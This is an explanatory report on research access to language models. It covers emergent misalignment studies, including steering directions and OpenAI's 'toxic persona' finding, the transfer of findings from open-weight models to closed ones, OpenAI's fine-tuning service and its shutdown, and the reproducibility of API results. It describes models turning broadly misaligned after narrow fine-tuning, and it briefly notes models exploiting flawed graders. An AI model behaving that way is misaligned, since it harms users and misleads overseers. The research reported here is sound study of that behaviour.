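The first researchers to study emergent misalignment inside a model used small open-weight models. Turner and colleagues (2025) searched for the simplest case that still showed the effect, and Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a similar model to find the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarizes both results. Turner's group tried models with as few as half a billion parameters. They could produce the effect by training one rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns,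 such an adapter would have 8,192 numbers. Some of their 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time.

Soligo's group then computed a vector v from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding v to the activations of a well-behaved model made it misaligned. Deleting v from several misaligned models that had been trained in different ways made them better behaved. This is much stronger evidence about the cause than replies alone, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and its behaviour changed as a result.

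Nadaf later intervened during the training itself. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Deleting these directions at every step of the fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. All the measurements come from one model, and the method isn't yet a practical remedy because the deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples.

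*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. This experiment also requires access to the model's activations, not just its replies.

But only OpenAI could check what happened inside GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect, first with insecure code and then with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few directions from a list, in this case of 2.1 million. Many of these directions corresponded to something a person could recognise.

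The researchers narrowed the directions down to ten in three steps. First, they compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning on 44 test questions, and kept the 1,000 directions that had become most active. Next, they steered the original model with each of these and looked for misaligned answers. Finally, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten directions that controlled misalignment most strongly.

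The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced the problem. They propose that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that the bad examples made it more likely to imitate one kind, even when answering the unrelated questions.

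They also found that the toxic persona direction may give early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the direction had already become more active, though the fine-tuned model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples was much higher, about 25% for health advice and 75% for code. An API customer testing the 5% model by its replies would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

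Correcting the misalignment required much less access than diagnosing it. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and anyone with a fine-tuning API could do that.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's access had limits too. They already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, another model could easily grade it, and they compared two versions of GPT-4o separated by only a short period of training. Finding an unknown problem after long training would be much harder. Outsiders can repeat the fine-tuning but not the search through 2.1 million directions, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of what was inside the model.

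### Do findings from open-weight models carry over?

The strongest models are closed, so findings from open-weight models may not carry over to them. A finding about a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, for example, may apply to little beyond other small Qwen models. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is a real problem, but that it has at least as much to do with a model's size as with whether its weights are open.

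Emergent misalignment shows why model size could matter. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on Betley's code examples, insecure code produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers. The educational version, the control that made Betley's result so striking, produced 4.5–8.0%, so it failed as a control. Someone who had only this model and judged it by its replies might never have discovered that the intention behind the code mattered.

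Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar across their 12 open-weight models. After training on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B consistently became misaligned. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, with GPT-4o included at an estimated 200 billion parameters. Training on bad medical advice raised misalignment scores in all 12 models, although some of the test questions were close to the subject of the training. So smaller models can show the effect, but researchers may need different training examples to produce it.

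*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it found no clear relationship with size among eight open-weight models. But the models it singles out have between 4 and 31 billion parameters, so both results could be right if the important change happens in larger models. The least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, possibly because LoRA had little effect on it.

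Large open-weight models seem to behave more like the closed ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The resulting models seemed fine on ordinary questions but misbehaved when the prompt mentioned coding, as did DeepSeek-V3.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters on insecure code, and alignment fell in all four. However, these experiments compare only behaviour, and two models can behave alike for different reasons.

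The best evidence that a mechanism carries over from one model to another is that Soligo's group and OpenAI got similar results. Soligo's group studied a small open-weight model, and OpenAI studied GPT-4o. They used different methods to find their directions, but both could increase or decrease misalignment by steering. This doesn't prove that the two models work in the same way, but it supports the idea. The comparison was possible only because OpenAI chose to investigate its own model and publish the results.

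In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta tried to measure carry-over more generally. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on yes-or-no questions about a short passage. For each question, they computed how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other, which requires only two log probabilities and so works through some APIs. Then they removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured how far the preference moved. If two models rely on the same sentences, removing those sentences should shift both models' preferences.

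They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit from the other model's numbers explains. For the typical pair of models, r² was 0.718 for the answers but only 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Between open-weight and closed models, the figures were 0.669 and 0.404. When they removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on the effects dropped to 0.168. So models often agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text. Some of the agreement on answers arose simply because both models identified the correct answer. Among passages with the same correct answer, most of the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on effects disappeared.

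Looking inside the open-weight models also failed to show whether they reasoned alike. Their attention patterns, which show how much each model draws on each earlier token, were very similar, with a typical r² of 0.904. But one model's patterns barely predicted which sentences affected another model's answer, so a researcher who inferred similar reasoning from similar attention would often be wrong.

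Some substitutes are much better than others, and the same substitute can work well for one question and poorly for another. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as a substitute for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining questions, Qwen identified it only 47% of the time. They conclude that researchers should measure how well a substitute works for their particular question.

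That advice is sensible, but it is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most. The test covers multiple-choice tasks rather than the long, open-ended work that people now give to models. It also needs log probabilities from the closed model, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them.

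## What does a fine-tuning API offer, and where does it stop?

Fine-tuning was the most common reason for researchers to need a model's weights. It is also the use that providers of closed models have come closest to supporting without releasing the weights. A customer of a fine-tuning API sends in examples and can then use a model customised with them. OpenAI's service is the best known, and Miller and colleagues judged it more customisable than other providers' services. But OpenAI is closing it, and remaining customers can start new training jobs only until early January 2027.

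### A job on OpenAI's service

The customer first writes a file of examples, one per line, each with a prompt and the reply the model should learn to give. An example can be a whole conversation, and the customer can mark replies in it that the model should not learn from. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to the default fine-tuning method, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. If 50 good examples make no difference, OpenAI advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more.

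After uploading the file, the customer chooses a base model and a training method. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes three common settings:

- **Epochs:** how many times the training program goes through the whole file.
- **Batch size:** how many examples it processes before each change to the weights.
- **Learning rate multiplier:** how large each change is, relative to a rate that OpenAI sets.

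With 1,000 examples, a batch size of 10 and 3 epochs, the program changes the weights 300 times. OpenAI recommends leaving all three settings on automatic at first. Customers who change them may find it hard to tell what the settings do. Miller and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the bar exam and found their understanding of the settings "limited by OpenAI documentation and API functionality".

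Training takes place on OpenAI's servers, where the customer can't watch it. The customer gets only a few running figures: the loss on the training examples, the loss on any examples held back for validation, and the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. The loss is normally

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ

where T is the number of tokens in the desired replies and pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the t-th of them. A sample report in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* has a validation loss of 0.134. Since e^(−0.134) is about 0.87, a model with that loss typically gives the right token a probability of 87%. If the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on the others, the model is probably memorising its examples. But these figures cover only the kind of prompt in the customer's own file, so they would not have revealed emergent misalignment, which showed up in answers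 to unrelated questions.

After training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. A model that passes gets a name beginning with "ft:". The customer uses this name in API requests, as with any other model, but never receives the weights.

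OpenAI also saves a copy of the model after each epoch, but keeps just the last three. A one-epoch run therefore leaves only the finished model. This limits safety research, because Schreiber and Goldstein's method of stopping training before misalignment appeared depended on copies saved every five steps.

### How much the limits mattered

According to Miller and colleagues, OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered eight models and three training methods as of June 2025. Customers could upload up to 512 MB of data and could ask OpenAI to raise that limit. OpenAI had changed the service twice during the CSET study, most recently by cutting the limit from 1 GB. A research group that had planned a project around the larger limit would have had to ask for an exception or start again with less data.

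For most fine-tuning, 512 MB is plenty. At roughly four characters per token, it holds about 130 million tokens, enough for many thousands of examples. But it is far too small for much continued pretraining, since BLOOM's training text was nearly 3,000 times as long.

The missing methods and controls were probably a bigger obstacle than the limit on file size. Miller and colleagues found that most of the papers that fine-tuned or examined open-weight models reported work that couldn't have been done with OpenAI's API. Some used methods that OpenAI didn't offer, others customised the training in ways it didn't allow, and others had too much data. In some cases the team couldn't tell whether there was too much data, because the papers didn't state how much they used. The team lists dozens of fine-tuning techniques, compared with three on OpenAI's service.

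Some important experiments were possible within the API's limits. One team fine-tuned GPT-3 and a Llama model on made-up statements and found that a model trained on "A is B" often couldn't work out that B is A. The team needed only 3,600 examples and the models' replies. Another team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to plan the movements of a self-driving car. They could compare its plans with those of human drivers, but the API didn't let them measure how long the model itself took to produce a plan, so they couldn't tell whether it was fast enough for a car on the road.

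### Three ways to train a model

By 2026, OpenAI offered three main methods. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists which models each one worked on.

| Method | What the customer supplies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with good replies | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano; GPT-4o for examples with images |
| Preference fine-tuning | Prompts, each with a better and a worse reply | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano |
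| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Prompts and a program that scores replies | o4-mini |

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples. It suits tasks with a clear right answer, such as sorting messages into categories or writing in a fixed format. Customers can also save money by collecting good replies from a large model and fine-tuning a smaller one on them.

Preference fine-tuning is for cases where it is easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one. In an example from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, someone asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred reply gives the forecast with temperatures, and the other says only that it isn't particularly cold. The standard loss for this method is

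L = −log σ(βΔ)

where σ is the same function that turned a probe's score into a probability. To get Δ, take the log probability of the better reply minus that of the worse one, and measure how much this gap has grown since training began. At the start Δ is 0 and L is 0.69. With β = 1, L falls to 0.31 when Δ reaches 1. With β = 0.1, Δ has to reach 10 for the same effect. A high β therefore keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. OpenAI lets customers set β between 0 and 2 or leave it on automatic.

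In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces several replies to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of each reply's score depends on whether the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") is right, and half on another model's rating of the explanation.

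This method gives customers more control than the other two, since they can write the grader themselves in Python. They can also pause a job to test the model, then resume training. But OpenAI warns that a model may learn to exploit flaws in the grader and get high scores without giving correct answers. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*, Thomson Reuters used an early version to improve its analysis of legal documents.

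OpenAI added the second and third methods too late for the papers in the CSET study to use them. Preference fine-tuning was already common in the research on open-weight models that Miller and colleagues reviewed. The API thus came to support some of what researchers had already been doing for years with downloaded weights.

### Why providers restrict fine-tuning

The simplest explanation is that providers want to protect trade secrets. Miller and colleagues think OpenAI's limits are partly meant to stop outsiders from working out how its models function and copying them. They expect providers of closed models to keep access narrow because wider access, though it would make the models more useful to researchers, could expose valuable information to competitors.

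Safety gives them another reason, because researchers have found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the customer doesn't intend it.

Cost probably matters too. A custom model depends on the base model it came from, so a provider with many custom models has to either keep old base models running for a few customers each or withdraw those customers' models. The provider also has to check every custom model for safety. For reinforcement fine-tuning jobs, OpenAI charges for the training but not for the time it spends checking the data or running safety tests.

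### OpenAI's wind-down

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing the service in stages. It had already announced in April that it would shut down o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, two of the base models, and in October it set a date for the rest.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create training jobs |
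| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI removes o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and custom versions of these and older models |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their custom versions |

OpenAI promised in May that custom models would keep working until it retired their base models. But a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will be able to use the result for only about eight days. Reinforcement fine-tuning ended even sooner in practice, because only o4-mini supported it.

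OpenAI's *Deprecations* commits the company to at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, only three months ahead. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice, and that customers will have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for all four models. It also says that some developers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity, which they have to negotiate with its sales team.

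Customers keep their examples and can use them to train another model, but they can't keep the custom model itself. They may therefore have to redo any work they put into testing it or building software around its particular behavior.

### Is fine-tuning still necessary?

OpenAI said it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones. Its email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), said that prompting was now cheaper and faster and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A year earlier, OpenAI had been recommending fine-tuning to businesses, comparing an ordinary GPT model to a suit from a shop and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

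This is surely partly true. Many customers used fine-tuning to get a consistent format or tone, and a model that follows instructions well can do that from a prompt. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, slow and risky compared with giving a leading model better context and tools.

But falling demand for OpenAI's service is weak evidence that customers had lost interest in fine-tuning. They could fine-tune GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, but not GPT-5.5, so they had to choose between a customised old model and a much better new one with a good prompt. Many might have paid to fine-tune the new one.

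OpenAI's guide also lists benefits of fine-tuning that better instruction-following doesn't fully replace. Fine-tuning can teach a model from more examples than fit in a single prompt. It can shorten prompts, which saves money when a company sends millions of them, and it can make a small, cheap model good enough for a particular task. Researchers who study fine-tuning, such as those working on emergent misalignment, need to train a model even if it already follows prompts well.

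Users who posted on OpenAI's forum were mostly unhappy that the company was winding down fine-tuning. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on a custom version of GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. Another expected six months' notice before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4.1 models, and complained that the remaining products didn't allow machine-learning experiments. A third suspected that OpenAI was short of GPUs. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a user guessed that the company wanted to save money and thought the decision weakened the main appeal of its services. These are a few comments from people who cared enough to post, so they don't show how most customers felt.

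Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, took the wind-down as good evidence that most AI engineers don't want to fine-tune models, according to Sawers. Voss also thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams and GPUs, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever. If that is right, a simple service for uploading examples is more trouble than most developers want and gives specialists too little control.

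### Where customers can still fine-tune closed models

Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Foundry platform. In February 2026, before OpenAI announced its wind-down, Microsoft promised existing customers in the blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that they could keep training the two models until at least the end of September. Microsoft will run these custom models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts down its own. For the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, Microsoft allows training until the base model retires and then runs custom versions for another year.

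Customers who want to move from OpenAI to Microsoft have to bring their training examples and train again. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, new customers also had to sign up with Microsoft by 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced that it was closing its own service.

Microsoft went further than OpenAI's public service in May 2026 by announcing reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, though with gated access (Microsoft, 2026). This is some evidence that customers, at least large businesses, want to fine-tune newer closed models.

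Sawers reported in the same month that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Fine-tuning of closed models has therefore moved towards cloud platforms that sell mainly to businesses. These platforms are not much help to an independent researcher who wants to repeat an experiment on GPT-4o, and they too keep the trained weights.

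### Tinker and other training services for open-weight models

Someone who wants more control can download an open-weight model and train it, but training a large model takes many GPUs, which are difficult to coordinate. Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025 to remove that obstacle (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). The customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, while Thinking Machines does the heavy computation on its own GPUs and handles hardware failures.

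Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes four main operations that the customer's program can call:

- `forward_backward` runs the model on some examples and calculates a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each trainable number changed slightly.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update those numbers.
- `sample` generates text from the current version of the model.
- `save_state` saves the current state of the training.

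In its simplest form, an update is

θ' = θ − ηg

where θ is one of the numbers, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate. If θ is 0.50, g is 2 and η is 0.01, the new value is 0.48. Tinker uses a more elaborate rule called Adam, which adjusts the size of the update for each number according to its recent gradients.

These operations are much more basic than OpenAI's "create a job", which makes them more flexible. For reinforcement learning, a customer's program can call `sample` several times for each prompt, score the replies, call `forward_backward` with a loss that favours the better ones, and then call `optim_step`. On OpenAI's service, the customer could write the scoring rule but couldn't change how the model learned from the scores. With Tinker, a researcher can invent a new loss function, change the examples halfway through training, or save a copy every five steps.

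Tinker's customers can also download the weights they have trained and run them elsewhere. This is possible because Tinker offers only open-weight models, from 1 billion to more than a trillion parameters, so anyone can already get the base model. If Thinking Machines closed Tinker, its customers would lose a convenient way to train but keep every model they had downloaded.

Less technical services than Tinker can offer this too. Nebius' *How to fine-tune your custom model* describes a process much like OpenAI's, in which the customer uploads a dataset, starts a job and monitors it, but the customer can download the model at the end. OpenAI's customers couldn't keep their custom models because OpenAI wanted to keep the base model private, not because of the upload format.

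Other companies offer similar services. Baseten offers operations with the same names as Tinker's and lets customers download their checkpoints. Fireworks AI offers supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Gemma, GLM and Llama models, and has an API for customers who want to write their own training loop. Microsoft has added open-weight models to Foundry's fine-tuning service, including Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

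Tinker offers only LoRA, which Thinking Machines considers especially good for reinforcement learning but is poorly suited to continued pretraining. In October 2025, Thinking Machines listed full fine-tuning and image input among the features it expected to add. It has since added image input, but according to its documentation, Tinker still doesn't do full fine-tuning.

Interpretability researchers would also find Tinker restrictive, because its main operations don't include reading or changing activations. A researcher could train a misaligned model on Tinker, download the weights to other hardware and look for a misalignment direction there. But Nadaf's experiment deleted particular directions from the activations at every training step, which requires control over the computation inside `forward_backward`, and Thinking Machines runs that computation. Someone who trained a trillion-parameter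 model on Tinker would also need a whole rack of GPUs to examine it.

Services like Tinker are better than OpenAI's fine-tuning API ever was for people who mainly want to customise a model and keep the result, as long as an open-weight model is good enough for the task. They can't help anyone who needs to train a particular closed model. A researcher who wants to know how fine-tuning changes GPT-6 still has to wait for OpenAI either to offer fine-tuning for that model or to run the experiment itself.

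## Can a result from an API-only model be reproduced?

A result from an API-only model usually can't be reproduced exactly, and sometimes it can't be reproduced at all. A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw or change the model at any time, and even an unchanged model may reply differently to the same request.

### When a company withdraws a model

Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code, was free to use from 2021. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would discontinue the model, on March 23 according to The Decoder. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post that week in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, counted 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in the abstract and described this as an undercount. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) put the number of affected papers at 100 or more.

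After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, but only for a limited time. It advised everyone else to switch to GPT-3.5. Switching didn't help anyone check an old result, because different numbers could come from either the new model or a mistake in the original paper.

OpenAI now usually gives more notice, but it still retires models quickly by the standards of science. It scheduled a group of snapshots (dated model versions) for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The group included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and the first GPT-4o. The first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, is due to follow on 11 December 2026, after only sixteen months.

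*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that a third of papers using closed models already depend on one that its provider has shut down. Medicine is particularly exposed to such shutdowns. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 clinical studies, in which OpenAI's models made up about 66% of the models tested.

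Studies are also hard to repeat for reasons other than model withdrawal. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) started with 69 software engineering articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced two, both only partially. Most of the obstacles also affect other software engineering research, and eight articles didn't name the model they had used. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to language models, so open weights alone would have made few of these studies reproducible.

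### When a model changes under the same name

By mid-2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, VentureBeat reported.

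But all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". Even when a model listed all the divisors it needed to try, it usually didn't try them. The article concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the study contained no evidence of lost ability. It also criticised the study's coding test, which failed any reply with extra text around the program and never checked whether the program was correct.

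Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. On the new mixture, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's fall could be a real loss of ability, since 84% is much better than guessing. But a program could also score about 84% by calling every number that ends in an even digit or a 5 composite and every other number prime, because about two-thirds of the composite numbers in the study's range, 1,000 to 20,000, end that way. The critics had deliberately left out numbers with small divisors. The dispute isn't fully settled, because Chen and colleagues also read eight of the March version's explanations and found the reasoning mostly sound. One of them, James Zou, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

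Nobody can now settle the question by rerunning the test through the ordinary API, because OpenAI removed the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June version for shutdown in October. It had already removed both versions of GPT-3.5.

A provider can switch an undated model name to a newer version, so researchers can avoid some of this drift by requesting a dated snapshot. But they still have to trust the provider not to change the snapshot or anything around it, such as filters and hidden instructions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites Grok, the chatbot on X, which ran with altered hidden instructions three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or bad updates.

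### Why identical requests get different replies

At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same request should get the same reply. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

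A GPU adds thousands of numbers to calculate each logit. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it may split the sums differently depending on the batch's size. One user's logits therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason replies vary. It rejects the common explanation that the GPU's parallel parts finish in a random order, since a server that received exactly the same batch again would produce identical results.

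These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run put "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two replies differ by a word, the rest can differ widely, because every later token depends on the text so far.

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU programs to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

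The variation can also change benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Doing the calculations with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation.

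In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) got bit-for-bit identical results for a model's largest calculations on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. They also found a much simpler cause of variation. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the date, so an experiment that runs past midnight sends the model different prompts.

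Having the weights doesn't remove these problems, but it lets a researcher choose and report the hardware, batch size and precision, which API customers can't do. For most studies, though, this is a smaller obstacle than withdrawal, because a researcher can ask each question many times and report the average and the spread, as Yuan and colleagues recommend.

### Which questions can each kind of model answer?

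Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are unsuitable for most research that aims to predict or explain a model's behavior or to compare the model with others. Their reasons are that the version studied may change or disappear, outsiders can't separate the model from the system around it, and the provider reveals too little.

| Research question | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
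| Can any system do this? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a model find a solution that people can check? | Yes | Yes |
| How does this model behave? | Only with a stable version | Yes |
| How do two models compare? | Only if researchers can also separate each model from its surrounding system | Yes |
| What do a model's outputs reveal about why it behaves as it does? | Only if the provider also reveals enough information | Yes |
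| What happens inside the model? | No | Sometimes; may need the data or training code |

The "only" entries describe what is possible in principle. A provider could promise long-term access to fixed versions. It could also offer the model without filters or hidden instructions, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that makes the necessary promises about versions. They also advise researchers not to choose a closed model just because it reportedly performs better.

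### Open-weight models in political science

The performance a researcher gives up by following that advice depends on the task. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) measured it for a common job in political science, sorting texts into categories such as topic or tone. The benchmark has 34 tasks, most with 500 texts. Hilbig ran five open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Mistral families on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory, and four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek through APIs.

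The main score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the model's positive labels that are right, with recall R, the share of true positives that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model labels 50 tweets as rude and 40 of them are, precision (P) is 0.8. If there were 80 rude tweets in total, recall (R) is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. For tasks with more than two categories, Hilbig averaged the F1 scores of the categories.

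Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.668, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.660. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the laptop models, scored 0.648. The best laptop model matched or beat the best API model on nine of the 34 tasks, but the best API model scored 0.015 higher on average. The gap nearly disappeared on simple tasks (0.740 against 0.735) and was larger on tasks with long instructions and many categories (0.605 against 0.555).

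The laptop was slow but usable. Gemma 4 31B typically took 29 minutes to process 500 texts, and the fastest model took five. Putting ten texts in each prompt saved time but sometimes failed badly. On one task, 72% of a Gemma model's answers were unusable.

Hilbig asked each model about each text only once, didn't tune the prompts for each model, and couldn't rule out that some texts had been in the training data. The benchmark also covers only classification. Even so, it suggests that many political scientists can use a model they can keep with little loss of accuracy, as long as they first test it on a few hundred hand-labelled texts. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) similarly recommends starting with small open models, because others can then replicate the work.

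### Where weights are not enough

Without the training data, a researcher can't tell whether a model that does well on a test was trained on the questions, or which documents it learned a particular fact from. To trace a fact, a researcher needs the data, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researcher can then find the documents that mention the fact, work out when the model was trained on them, and compare checkpoints from before and after. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia (from EleutherAI), OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and SmolLM as model families released with weights, data, training code and checkpoints. Repeating the training from different random starting points also helps, since a pattern that appears in only one run may be an accident.

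Researchers who use a hosted copy of an open-weight model face a different problem, because the host may have changed it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected replies to the same prompts from the published weights (A) and from a host (B). They measured the difference as

D = s(A,A) + s(B,B) − 2s(A,B)

where s is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt match. If replies from different sources match as often as replies from the same source, D is close to 0. They then checked whether chance could explain the D they found. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 hosted copies of Llama models differed detectably from the weights Meta had published. Some were further from Meta's version than an entirely different model would have been. The test can't show why, but hosts may quantise a model to save money, add a watermark or get a setting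 wrong.

Hosts also change models over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. The method only works on services that return log probabilities, so this doesn't show that closed models are more stable.

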